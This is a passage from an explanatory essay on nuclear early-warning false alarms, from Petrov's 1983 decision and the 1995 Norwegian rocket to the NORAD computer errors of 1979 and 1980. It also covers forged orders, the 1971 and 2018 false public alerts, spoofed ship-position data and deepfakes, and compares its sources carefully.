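His main reason was the number of missiles, because he believed that the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Chatham House, a London research institute, adds that he didn't expect a first strike to come from only one base. He also doubted that the Americans would attack without warning, even though relations were extremely tense and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

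Petrov also had good reasons to distrust the satellites. Chatham House reports that 12 Oko satellites had already failed, and that Petrov, an engineer by background, had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. His console gave the warning the highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he apparently didn't think a warning could be that reliable under those conditions.

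The lack of radar confirmation, often given as another reason, was weak evidence at the time. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they had risen above the horizon, which gave at most about 15 minutes' warning. A missile from Montana would take about half an hour to arrive, so the radars would have detected nothing in the first five minutes even if the attack was real. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the radars would have picked up real missiles minutes later. The lack of detections could therefore confirm that Petrov was right only after he had made his decision.

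Accounts also differ on what Petrov could see. Podvig writes that operators could see the images from the satellite's sensors as well as the computer's assessment, and that the images didn't confirm any launches. Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented visual confirmation, and that readings from other satellites matched the first warning. If Podvig is right, Petrov had direct evidence against the computer's assessment, but in the Chatham House version he had little more than his knowledge of the system and his beliefs about how a war would start.

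Petrov, a well-informed officer with a few minutes to decide, later said that he had thought the odds were "50/50", and he still had to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong. His estimate was probably too pessimistic. Even in a tense autumn, a warning from one new type of sensor was much more likely to be false than real, and the small number of missiles it reported made it even less believable.

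### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

According to memoirs and interviews, the software reported an attack, and Petrov correctly told the next command post that the report was false. The popular story also credits him with preventing a full-scale nuclear war. Whether he did depends on what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the alarm, and the popular story has several problems on this point.

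Petrov didn't control whether his superiors heard about the alarm, because the computer sent it to the early-warning army automatically. The alarm seems to have gone all the way to the General Staff, which received alarms fairly regularly. Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), lists at least three levels of assessment and decision above Petrov's center: the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff.

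Podvig also disputes the popular story's assumption that the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning. Soviet planners had considered that option but chose a "deep second strike", in which the country would absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. They were confident that enough missiles would survive, and radars on Soviet territory couldn't detect an attack early enough to give leaders much time. By 1983, the military was working towards launching while an attack was under way, but leaders would still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching.

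Under this procedure, the most the leadership could have done before any explosions was to issue a "preliminary command". This would have made Soviet launch systems able to carry out a launch order, which they physically could not do in peacetime. It would have been a serious step, but it wasn't an order to fire. Podvig found no evidence that anyone at the General Staff considered issuing one.

Chatham House takes a more alarming view, writing that the false alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation". "Very easily" is hard to defend, because Chatham House accepts in the same account that the Soviet posture was probably to launch under attack rather than on warning.

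Podvig's argument also has limits. Because few Soviet documents are available, the lack of evidence that commanders took the alarm seriously is only weak evidence that they didn't. He also describes what the procedure required, and frightened leaders might have departed from it. Podvig says that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack. Still, the alarm could have caused a war only if several command posts had missed the error and the leadership had abandoned its own plan for retaliation.

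Petrov's decision was still admirable. The system's designers were proud that computers, rather than people, made the assessment, and he contradicted the computer without knowing what would follow. He believed that the investigators then tried to make him a scapegoat. In 2004 he said he had received no decoration because giving him one would have meant blaming somebody, above all the system's developers.

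### Norway, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the Northern Lights. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 km. On the way, it entered the view of a Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula. The radar was 470 miles from the launch site, according to the US Congressional Budget Office's *Improving Russia's Access to Early-Warning Information* (1998).

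The radar correctly detected a large rocket, and the warning system seems to have generated an alarm. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was much bigger than anything launched from Andøya before, so past experience was a poor guide. The launch location also raised concern. In Frontline's *Russian Roulette*, Bruce Blair explained that the Russian military always took unidentified launches from the Norwegian or Barents Sea seriously because American Trident submarines sometimes patrolled there.

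Norway had announced the launch in advance and listed the areas where ships should watch for falling debris. The notice most likely never reached the radar crew, and perhaps not the early-warning command center either, so the crew had to identify the rocket from its track.

Accounts of what happened next differ greatly. *Strategic Command and Control*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, says that the radar operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A general on duty received the report on a special terminal and sent it to the highest levels. He may have feared that even a single missile could carry a warhead designed to explode high above Russia and produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics. According to this account, the alarm activated President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", the Cheget terminal, and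 for a few minutes the Russians believed that an American submarine had fired at them. Some accounts say it took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea.

Much of this rests on Yeltsin's statement the next day that he had used the Cheget to speak to his military leaders, which Podvig doubts. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on 25 January, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin on 26 January. The first press reports were also unreliable. The news agency Interfax reported that Russian missile defenses had shot the rocket down, but Russia had no such defenses in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

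A decade after the launch, Podvig (2005) wrote in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* that the alarm had apparently reached the top level by the time the military recognized that the rocket was harmless, but that officials had never disclosed the details. The Russian military said that the system had worked as intended and stopped the alarm at the right time. CISAC's *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It* goes further, saying that accidental war was never a possibility because the military had identified the rocket before the alarm reached Yeltsin. Podvig worked at CISAC, a Stanford research center, in 2005, so this may not be an independent judgment.

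Satellites may also have helped. The Cato Institute credits Russia's working satellites with reassuring its leaders that no attack was under way. They could have shown that no missiles were rising from American missile fields, and so that the rocket wasn't the start of a larger attack from land. If they were of the original Oko type, they were less useful for ruling out a single missile from a submarine, because the military had ordered a different kind of satellite to cover launch areas at sea.

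The skeptical account seems stronger to me on the main point. Even if the leaders did hold a conference, they could have gone no further than the preliminary command under the standard procedure, and there is no account of them issuing it. It is still uncertain whether Yeltsin ever faced a decision.

That uncertainty affects estimates of the risk of accidental war. The model by Barrett and colleagues used the 1995 alarm as its only case of a false alarm that reached the top level in calm times without causing a launch. If the military had already identified the rocket when Yeltsin heard about it, the case shows little about how a leader would respond to an alarm that seemed real, and the model has no other case of this kind.

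### What the designers had left out

Designers can write rules only for the situations they think of. Thule's designers hadn't allowed for radar echoes from the moon. Oko's had thought carefully about sunlight but not about clouds reflecting it, and the Russian radar crew had no record of such a large rocket from Andøya. Mount Hebo is a less certain example because nobody established the cause. If it was an object falling out of orbit, the designers had included that category, but their rules for recognizing it failed. The Kurile launch differs from these cases because the system identified the missiles correctly but produced an unusual estimate of where they might land.

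This helps explain why high confidence ratings were so little use at Mount Hebo and Serpukhov-15. A classifier can rate how closely a signal matches a missile compared with its other categories, but that rating doesn't measure the chance that the signal comes from something outside all of them. If sunlight on a cloud matches a missile's plume closely enough, it will get a high rating, just as a real plume would.

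People can prepare for a harmless cause once they know about it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time* (1999) reported that Russian sensors detected another Norwegian research rocket in January 1999 and confirmed that it posed no threat. The first encounter is harder because there is no rule for it yet. The officers at Mount Hebo and Serpukhov-15 reached the right answer by looking beyond the signal and asking whether another radar had detected the missile and whether anyone would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles.

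## When have computers reported attacks that no sensor had seen?

The false alarms at Thule, Serpukhov-15 and Olenegorsk began when sensors detected something real. In the American alarms of November 1979 and May and June 1980, the satellites and radars were working normally and detected no missiles, but a simulated attack or a damaged message appeared on the screens officers used for real warnings. Two incidents in the early 1960s had already exposed similar weaknesses.

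### A dead line in 1961 and a test tape in 1962

On the night of 24 November 1961, SAC's headquarters lost contact with NORAD and the BMEWS radars. SAC had several lines to them, on routes it believed were independent, so a breakdown seemed unlikely. The alternative was that an attack had destroyed the other ends. SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A bomber already flying near Thule then radioed the radar station there and confirmed that nobody had attacked it. All the lines in fact passed through one relay station in Colorado, where an overheated motor had cut them off.

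SAC's officers were right that several independent lines would hardly ever fail together, but these lines shared a relay station, which made a simultaneous failure far more likely than the officers realized.

The second incident came on the morning of 28 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when a radar crew at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. The crew had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Other radars that could have checked the report were not operating. The predicted impact time passed without an explosion, and the crew found the mistake. False warnings during the crisis were virtually unknown for many years, according to the National Security Archive, which cites Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

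Moorestown is a mixed case, because the radar had detected a real object but the missile existed only on the tape. To expose the error, an officer would have had to ask whether the object's track matched the reported attack, not just whether a sensor had detected anything.

### How a simulated attack reached the live screens

In 1979, NORAD was still completing its 427M computer system, which GAO described as having 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. NORAD tested new software on the same system that handled live warnings. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had recommended a separate computer for testing but were turned down for lack of funds.

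On 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation was part of a software test and nobody could explain why it moved to the live display.

The sources agree about where the false data came from, but not about how it got onto the screens. NORAD's investigators spent four months trying to find out how it did. In a March 1980 letter, since published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, reported that they could not reproduce the failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

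NORAD's system sent the warning automatically to command centers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The four American command posts were all displaying the same output from NORAD, so their agreement added no evidence of an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that seeing the same attack at all four posts nevertheless made a local fault seem unlikely.

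The simulation was also meant to imitate a full-scale attack, so the pattern of missiles gave officers little reason to doubt it. According to the Brown memorandum that Odom passed on, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they properly began the procedures for a mass raid.

The direct sensor feeds revealed the error. Officers at SAC and the NMCC noticed anomalies within a minute, and inconsistencies emerged at NORAD at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected none of the launches on NORAD's display, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way. Because officers in 1979 knew that the sensors were working, the lack of detections was strong evidence that there was no attack. SAC couldn't draw that conclusion from the radars' silence in 1961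 because it had lost contact with them.

Brown wrote that the officers on the Threat Assessment Conference conclusively judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data was live for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to declare its confidence that no attack was under way. The National Security Archive also gives eight minutes, and says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The times may differ because Brown counted to the conference's conclusion and the other two sources counted to NORAD's formal assessment.

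### Did bomber crews board their aircraft in 1979?

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post definitely took off. Brown listed both launches among the things that had gone wrong and told Carter that officials were reviewing the procedures. The State Department told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but the National Security Archive writes that there had been no such alert.

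Later accounts describe a much larger reaction. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes to prepare for takeoff. But Brown told Carter that SAC had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and that nobody had ordered any US nuclear force to raise its alert.

The documents support Brown. He was writing in secret to the president within two weeks of the alarm. He also didn't make a habit of hiding this kind of step from Carter. In June 1980 he told him plainly that SAC had started its bombers' engines. Later writers may have confused the two alarms.

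But under SAC's standing instructions, a display of hundreds of missiles should have sent the crews to their aircraft. The duty officer may have used the direct feeds to dismiss the warning before acting on it. Brown was also trying to reassure the president that the system was sound, so an original SAC log from that day would be better evidence than his summary.

### Test data passes as real again in March 1980

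Simulated missiles entered the system twice more within four months, despite new precautions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases.

On 5 March, technicians were testing the new West Coast PAVE PAWS radar, which was not yet in service. Two simulations ran correctly. During a third, the radar's computer wrongly matched a simulated target with a real one and reported it to NORAD, which began a Missile Display Conference a minute later.

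The next day, NORAD, SAC and the NMCC were testing the link from a satellite ground station in Australia. Everyone involved had 72 hours' notice, a general was monitoring the test, and the command posts were already connected by telephone. Somebody then put a switch in the wrong position, which sent the test data out as real. The Joint Chiefs blamed the operator in Australia, but the Pentagon's head of research, William Perry, wrote that a controller at Buckley, in Colorado, had given the Australian station the wrong instruction.

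No forces reacted on either day. On 6 March, this was largely because the officers expected simulated missiles and could ask the test team about them straight away. In November, the NMCC did not know about the simulation until it appeared as an attack. The advance notice in March gave people an obvious explanation for what they were seeing, though it didn't make the equipment any better at separating test data from real data.

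### When was the "3 a.m. call"?

The most famous story about the November alarm may be about a different night. Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later ran the CIA, published it in 1996 as Brzezinski had told it to him, and the National Security Archive quotes his account. In this account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and reported that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter, and told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

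Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to 9 November 1979, the date used in the Archive's 2012 account. UPI (2019) also puts the alarm itself at 3 a.m. But published histories usually put the November alarm at about 10:50 a.m. in Washington, when a call is unlikely to have woken Brzezinski.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 fits the hour much better. It began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, and the displays showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, close to the numbers Gates gives. SAC also sent its crews to their aircraft that night. But the cause was a faulty chip, not a tape. The National Security Archive also quotes Odom's comment on the 3 June conference: "I monitored the call last night – eerie." That would be a strange thing to write to Brzezinski if Odom had telephoned him three times during the alarm.

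WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe* reports that in a 2013 interview Brzezinski gave the date as 19 November 1979, but his memory doesn't settle the matter. Odom's four o'clock call in October 1979 may also have become part of the story, although that alarm involved only one missile and the Pentagon officer decided not to bring in Brzezinski.

The call to Brzezinski more likely came on 3 June 1980, but the story still depends on one man's recollection. In 1979, officials told *The New York Times* that the November warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. The Archive treats this as misleading because of the call, but if the call came in June, the statement may have been true.

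### How zeros became missiles

The 1980 alarms started with a message that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts so that they could tell whether their lines were open. The message dealt with the problem SAC had faced in 1961, when it couldn't distinguish a broken line from an attack.

The designers gave this routine message the same format as a real attack warning, with spaces for the number of submarine-launched and land-based missiles. In peacetime the computer filled these spaces with zeros, so a single wrong digit could turn a line check into a report of an attack, which the receiving computer would display automatically.

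In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the wrong digits came from one of the minicomputers that formatted results for transmission after NORAD's main computers had analyzed the sensor data. The minicomputer had begun inserting 2s at random. The fault affected different command posts at different times, and different parts of the message, so the posts received conflicting reports.

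Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, which Hart and Goldwater identify as a type 74175. It stores four bits, each a 0 or a 1. In the usual binary code, the digit 0 is 0000 and the digit 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit can change a 0 into a 2. This fits most of the false counts, which were 2, 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020.

A fault that produced 2s doesn't fit all of the false missile counts. On 28 May, the alternate command post's display showed 9,000 missiles, and on 6 June the NMCC's showed six. In the same code, 9 is 1001 and 6 is 0110, so each differs from 0 by two bits. Neither Brown nor the senators explained how the same fault could also produce these numbers.

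There was also some doubt about the chip itself. Several laboratories examined tarnish on its pins and concluded that the tarnish had not caused the fault, but Ford Aerospace still identified the chip as the cause. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again. The chip was very probably the cause, but a fault that comes and goes is hard to confirm.

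A basic error check could have stopped the false messages, whatever their exact cause. One method is to add an extra bit, called a parity bit, that keeps the total number of 1s even. The digit 0000 gets a parity bit of 0. If a fault changes the digit to 0010, the total becomes odd and the receiver can detect the error. A single parity bit misses errors that change two bits, so engineers often use a cyclic redundancy check, which calculates a longer code from the whole message and catches many more combinations of errors.

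A check can catch a fault only if it begins before the point where the fault occurs. If the minicomputer had inserted a 2 and then calculated the code, the code would have matched the false message. GAO concluded that the software checks on outgoing warnings had been insufficient, and NORAD later added checks that followed each message throughout its preparation.

NORAD's own officers couldn't see the error because the data for their display bypassed the faulty minicomputer, and they had no screen showing what the other posts were receiving. NORAD could therefore truthfully report that it had detected nothing while its equipment was sending warnings of thousands of incoming missiles to SAC.

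### Minute by minute on 3 June 1980

The fault first appeared on 28 May. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate command post's showed 9,000 for a similarly short time. The numbers disappeared before anyone acted on them, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

The next false warning lasted much longer. The most detailed chronology is a NORAD paper from July 1980, which the National Security Archive published as *3/6 June False Indications*. Its times are three hours ahead of the Washington times in Hart and Goldwater's report, so the table below takes the hour from their report and most of the minutes from the NORAD paper. Some of the steps in between come from Brown's memo.

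| Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:21 | The NMCC's display shows missiles that do not threaten North America |
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 02:27 | SAC sounds the alarm that sends crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD gives the all-clear because no sensor has detected a missile |
| 02:29 | SAC changes its crews' orders, probably telling them to stop the engines but stay on board |
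| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The NMCC's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | The NMCC duty officer begins a Missile Display Conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The NMCC duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
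| 02:57 | The Threat Assessment Conference ends |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Shortly after the first conference began, a display also indicated that 220 land-based missiles had already landed. The officers watching it had good reason to doubt this, since nobody had reported any explosions.

The false warning was less convincing than the one in November. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the posts had recognized it as an error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the posts were seeing different things. In November, only the first of these clues had been fully available, because every post received the same simulation, which followed the pattern of a real attack.

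### Why did the alarm continue after NORAD said no?

NORAD gave its all-clear three minutes after the first false display, but the alarm lasted another half hour. Hart and Goldwater say this was because the NMCC duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat.

This is hard to accept as a complete explanation. The four command posts were already talking to each other, and NORAD had assessed the information as false nine minutes earlier. The call was meant to calm everyone down, but moving it to the next level instead of ending it set off preparations for an attack, including the takeoff in the Pacific, the most visible military reaction of the night. According to the National Security Archive, that aircraft stayed in the air for several hours.

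One possible reason is that the earlier assessments lacked formal authority. The sources don't identify who at NORAD judged the information false at 02:40. Hart and Goldwater write that, after the higher conference had begun, NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat, and Brown told Carter that the officers asked NORAD for an assessment at that stage. The duty officer may have needed the commander's confirmation to close the matter, even though he already knew the alarm was false.

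NORAD's officers were also telling the NMCC that there were no missiles while NORAD's computer continued to report them. An officer in the Pentagon couldn't see that NORAD's staff were looking at a different display. Until he learned this, he may have wondered whether they were missing some of the data. NORAD gave its all-clear at 02:28, before the displays showed 2,020 missiles at SAC and 200 at the NMCC, and each new number raised the question of whether the attack was real again.

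The officers also had reason to be cautious because a real attack could still follow a false warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack after a burst of erroneous data. Someone who dismissed everything on the screen after the first mistake might have missed it. The direct feeds let the officers keep watching for real missiles without treating the false numbers as a threat, but the procedures apparently offered no simple way to declare one display broken and keep using the others.

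Confusion about the rules may have added to the delay. A document in the National Archives describes a conference call ten days later in which the Joint Staff's director of operations made sure that all the commands understood what to do about missile warnings. The call would have been less necessary if everyone had acted consistently on 3 June.

The sources disagree on several details. Hart and Goldwater write that SAC telephoned NORAD soon after the first display and learned that the sensors had detected nothing, but neither NORAD's chronology nor Brown's memo mentions this call. If it happened before 02:27, SAC started the engines after NORAD had denied an attack.

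Brown also wrote that no other command center was displaying a warning when SAC's first appeared. But according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon, the crew of the president's airborne command post received notice of a large submarine attack and taxied into position for takeoff. The senior watch officer then told them to stay where they were because the missiles had disappeared from the NMCC's screens. This implies that the NMCC had been displaying the attack too, perhaps well before 02:37.

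### The error returns on 6 June

After the first long alarm, NORAD kept running its computers in the same configuration, hoping that the fault would recur so that it could trace the source. It also installed software to catch the false messages. The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and Brown reported that the new software had failed to stop it.

SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds, the NMCC's display showed six and the alternate command post's showed 2,020. After two minutes, SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and the NMCC began a Missile Display Conference. NORAD formally reported no attack about a minute and a half later, and the conference ended four minutes after the first display. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. SAC ended its alert three minutes after they stopped.

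The officers at the NMCC handled the second alarm better. Odom wrote the same day, in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that they had kept it below the level of a Threat Assessment Conference and that the president's airborne command post had not moved. GAO later listed 6 June among the Threat Assessment Conferences, apparently by mistake, since Odom, Brown and NORAD all describe only the lower-level call.

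SAC's reaction is harder to justify, even though starting the engines does little harm. SAC had received almost the same false report three days earlier, and NORAD had since deliberately returned the equipment to the same configuration. A fault was therefore a far more likely explanation than on 3 June, and the direct feeds again showed no attack. Under SAC's instructions, any indication was still a reason to act, even if it came from a display that everyone knew was unreliable.

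NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Brown had told Carter in November that the warning system was fundamentally sound. In June, he wrote that the new failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that officers who had seen so many false alarms might ignore a real one.

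## Could forged orders or forged data pass as real?

In June 1980, the faulty chip produced false warnings, and the command posts' computers displayed them because they arrived on the right line and in the right format. An adversary could try to deceive the system deliberately in the same way, with a forged warning or a forged order.

No public record shows a missile crew accepting a forged launch order. In the best-documented cases of false messages, an authorized person used a genuine system by mistake.

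### What codes, second people and locks can stop

A crew in a missile bunker can't see who sent an order, so it compares a code in the order with a secret copy it already holds. If the two match, the order almost certainly came from somebody with access to the codes.

An attacker is very unlikely to guess a code. If a code had six characters, for example, each a letter or a digit, one random guess would have a 1 in 36⁶ chance of being right, or about 1 in 2.2 billion. The more realistic dangers are a stolen code and a legitimate holder who makes a mistake.

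An error check can't replace authentication. After the 1980 alarms, NORAD added a cyclic redundancy check to catch messages that its equipment had garbled. A forger could attach a correct check of this kind to a false message because calculating it doesn't require a secret, as authentication does. Stronger authentication methods also tie the proof to the exact text and time of the message, so that nobody can alter a genuine order or resend an old one without detection.

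A two-person rule requires two people to agree before a step takes effect. It prevents one officer from launching missiles alone, whether from malice or a misreading. Suppose each officer would accept a false order 1 time in 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept it only 1 time in 10,000. But a false order with valid codes looks equally genuine to both officers, so the second one may add almost no protection.

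Some weapons also have a coded lock that the crew can't open without another code from higher up. The lock protects against thieves and against a crew that decides to fire without orders. It would also stop a crew that believed a forged order, unless the forger had supplied the unlocking code.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Codes in the order | An impostor without the codes | A stolen code, or an authorized sender's mistake |
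| Two-person rule | One person acting alone or misreading an order | A false order that convinces both people |
| Coded lock | A crew, thief or forger without the unlocking code | An order that includes the right code |

None of these safeguards checks whether the sender meant to send the order. That makes the exercise Blair described, in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one, more worrying than an outsider guessing at codes.

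### Did crews on Okinawa receive a launch order in 1962?

John Bordne, a former Air Force missile mechanic, claims that his crew received a mistaken launch order on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. He was on duty in a bunker on Okinawa with four nuclear missiles. According to Bordne, the order was correctly coded, but his captain, William Bassett, became suspicious because only one of the missiles was aimed at the Soviet Union. A lieutenant in another bunker was going ahead with the launch, so Bassett sent two armed men to stop him. Bassett then asked the major who had sent the order to confirm or cancel it, and the major cancelled it within seconds.

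The Japanese journalist Masakatsu Ota brought the story to a wide audience. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015) treated it as a real near-launch. His news agency, Kyodo, had reported that another crew member confirmed it.

Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, then investigated and found very little support for Bordne's account. It identified the other crew member, who said he had been in the power room and had never known of a launch order until Bordne told him decades later. Six other airmen who had worked at the Okinawa sites disputed the account. One objected that Bordne could not have known the missiles' targets, and another that his own inspection team would have been "neck-deep" in any investigation. Bassett has died, and Air Force historians found no record of the incident.

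The missing record doesn't disprove the claim. Scott Sagan, who has studied nuclear accidents, told the newspaper that embarrassing events are sometimes covered up. But the claim rests on one witness, whom several colleagues contradict, so it is too weak to count as a known case. If it did happen, the codes failed to stop the order, and the crew avoided a launch because the target list was odd and the captain asked for confirmation.

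### The right code word for a false alert, February 1971

There is much better evidence for a mistake in the US Emergency Broadcast System, which let the president interrupt radio and television programs during a war. Stations received the order by teletype, a printer connected to the news agencies' wires, and checked the order's code word against a secret list.

On 20 February 1971, an operator at the warning center in Cheyenne Mountain used the wrong tape for the routine weekly test. He had three tapes in front of him, one for the test and two for real emergencies. The message he sent directed stations to stop normal broadcasting immediately and included the code word "hatefulness". A first-hand account from a Chicago station, published by the Goethe-Institut, describes staff opening a sealed red envelope and finding that this was the word listed for that day.

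The list also had a second word, "impish", for ending an alert. Requiring a code for cancellations makes it harder for an enemy to cancel a real warning, but it also meant the operators needed a code to correct their own mistake, and they couldn't find it. *For 40 Minutes in 1971, It Seemed the End Was Near* (Blakemore, 2017) recounts six failed attempts to cancel the alert. One attempt, 26 minutes after the alert, used "hatefulness" again. The valid cancellation came after about 40 minutes, although Time magazine put it at 37.

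Blakemore describes widespread panic and interruptions at every station in the country. This is probably an exaggeration, since Time mentioned only "scores" of stations. By one estimate, about a fifth of the stations that received the order followed the procedure completely. Many ignored it because it arrived when they were expecting a test. They were right that a mistake was much more likely than a war, but the same reasoning would have led them to ignore a real order that arrived at test time.

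Officials later moved the emergency tapes away from the transmitting machines. For a time, they also checked any national alert with the White House before broadcasting it, which added about a minute.

### Hawaii, January 2018

On 13 January 2018, during a drill, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "this is not a drill". *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the first findings of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had phoned the warning officers, pretending to be from the military's Pacific Command, and played them a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill", which was not supposed to be part of the exercise.

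One officer reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise". At 8:07, this officer chose a live alert from a menu that also listed test alerts. The software displayed the same prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked yes.

The other officers in the room had heard the word "exercise" and knew there was no missile, but the procedure didn't require anybody to ask them. A two-person rule, which the agency introduced afterwards, would probably have worked well here because the second person had heard what the first had missed.

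Correcting the alert took much longer than discovering the mistake. Within three minutes, the agency had informed the governor and Pacific Command, which already knew that nobody had launched a missile. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20 but didn't send one to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. A missile from North Korea would have landed more than 20 minutes before the phone correction.

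Governor David Ige blamed the delay partly on the need for authorization from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Wiley's timeline suggests that getting authorization caused little of the delay. State officials didn't meet to discuss a correction until 8:27, and when they reached FEMA a few minutes later, everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds. The state agency had never planned for a false alert, so it had no correction ready. Staff began creating one at 8:31, and Wiley gives no reason for the remaining 14 minutes of the delay.

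In a later survey, 28% of respondents said they had initially believed the alert and another 45% said they had been unsure. Fowlkes (2018) told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that the mistake had made future alerts less credible, which could be dangerous in a real emergency.

### Fake evacuation orders in South Korea, September 2017

Although public alerts can't launch missiles, a foreign government might see one as a sign that the United States was preparing for war, and somebody could forge an alert to create that impression.

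On 21 September 2017, less than three weeks after a North Korean nuclear test, some US service members in South Korea and their families received fake texts and Facebook messages saying that military families and non-essential civilian staff had been ordered to evacuate. Stars and Stripes (2017) reported that recipients alerted the authorities, that news of the hoax spread within an hour, and that nobody was known to have acted on the order. *U.S. army probes fake evacuation orders sent to U.S. military, families* (Yang, 2017) reported that the military had opened an investigation. The military doesn't seem to have publicly identified the sender.

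This forgery didn't defeat any codes. The sender used ordinary phones and social media, and the recipients exposed the hoax by checking with their chain of command.

The risk was that North Korea might believe the fake evacuation order. Hayes (2018), in *US Forces Korea*, explains that the order caused concern because the start of an evacuation could indicate that the United States intended to use force. However, Hayes also found that a real evacuation would be so complicated that the military could hardly prepare for it in secret. North Korean intelligence could therefore look for families gathering at assembly points and for transport to take them away, signs that are much harder to forge than a text message.

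### False ship positions and false missile data

Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, mainly to avoid collisions, and public websites collect the broadcasts. In June 2021, fabricated tracks in this data showed two NATO warships, Britain's HMS Defender and the Netherlands' HNLMS Evertsen, sailing from Odesa, in Ukraine, to the approaches of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported that both ships had stayed in Odesa, where live webcams showed them at the dock.

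The false tracks were plausible, since Defender did sail through disputed waters off Crimea a few days later. But the broadcasts include no proof of who sent them, so this case is weak evidence about how hard it would be to falsify data from a warning satellite. It does show the value of a second source that the forger doesn't control. The webcams exposed the false tracks, much as the direct sensor feeds exposed the simulated attack on NORAD's screens in November 1979.

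The 1979 alarm also suggests how difficult a convincing fake would be. The officers' checks would have exposed false data on NORAD's display within a few minutes unless matching data also appeared in the separate satellite and radar feeds. Sensor inputs crafted to fool an AI classifier would be another form of spoofing.

An adversary might benefit even from false data that nobody believes. An attacker could fill the screens with obviously false data before launching real missiles, so that officers distrusted the genuine warning. Hart and Goldwater worried about a real attack that followed stray data, but they didn't mention an enemy planting that data, and they attributed the computer errors they knew about to random failures rather than outside causes.

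### What could a fake video of a leader do?

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video, image or sound recording of something that never happened. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023), Byman, Gao and colleagues argue that although deception has always been part of war, nearly any party to a conflict can now imitate its opponent's political and military leaders.

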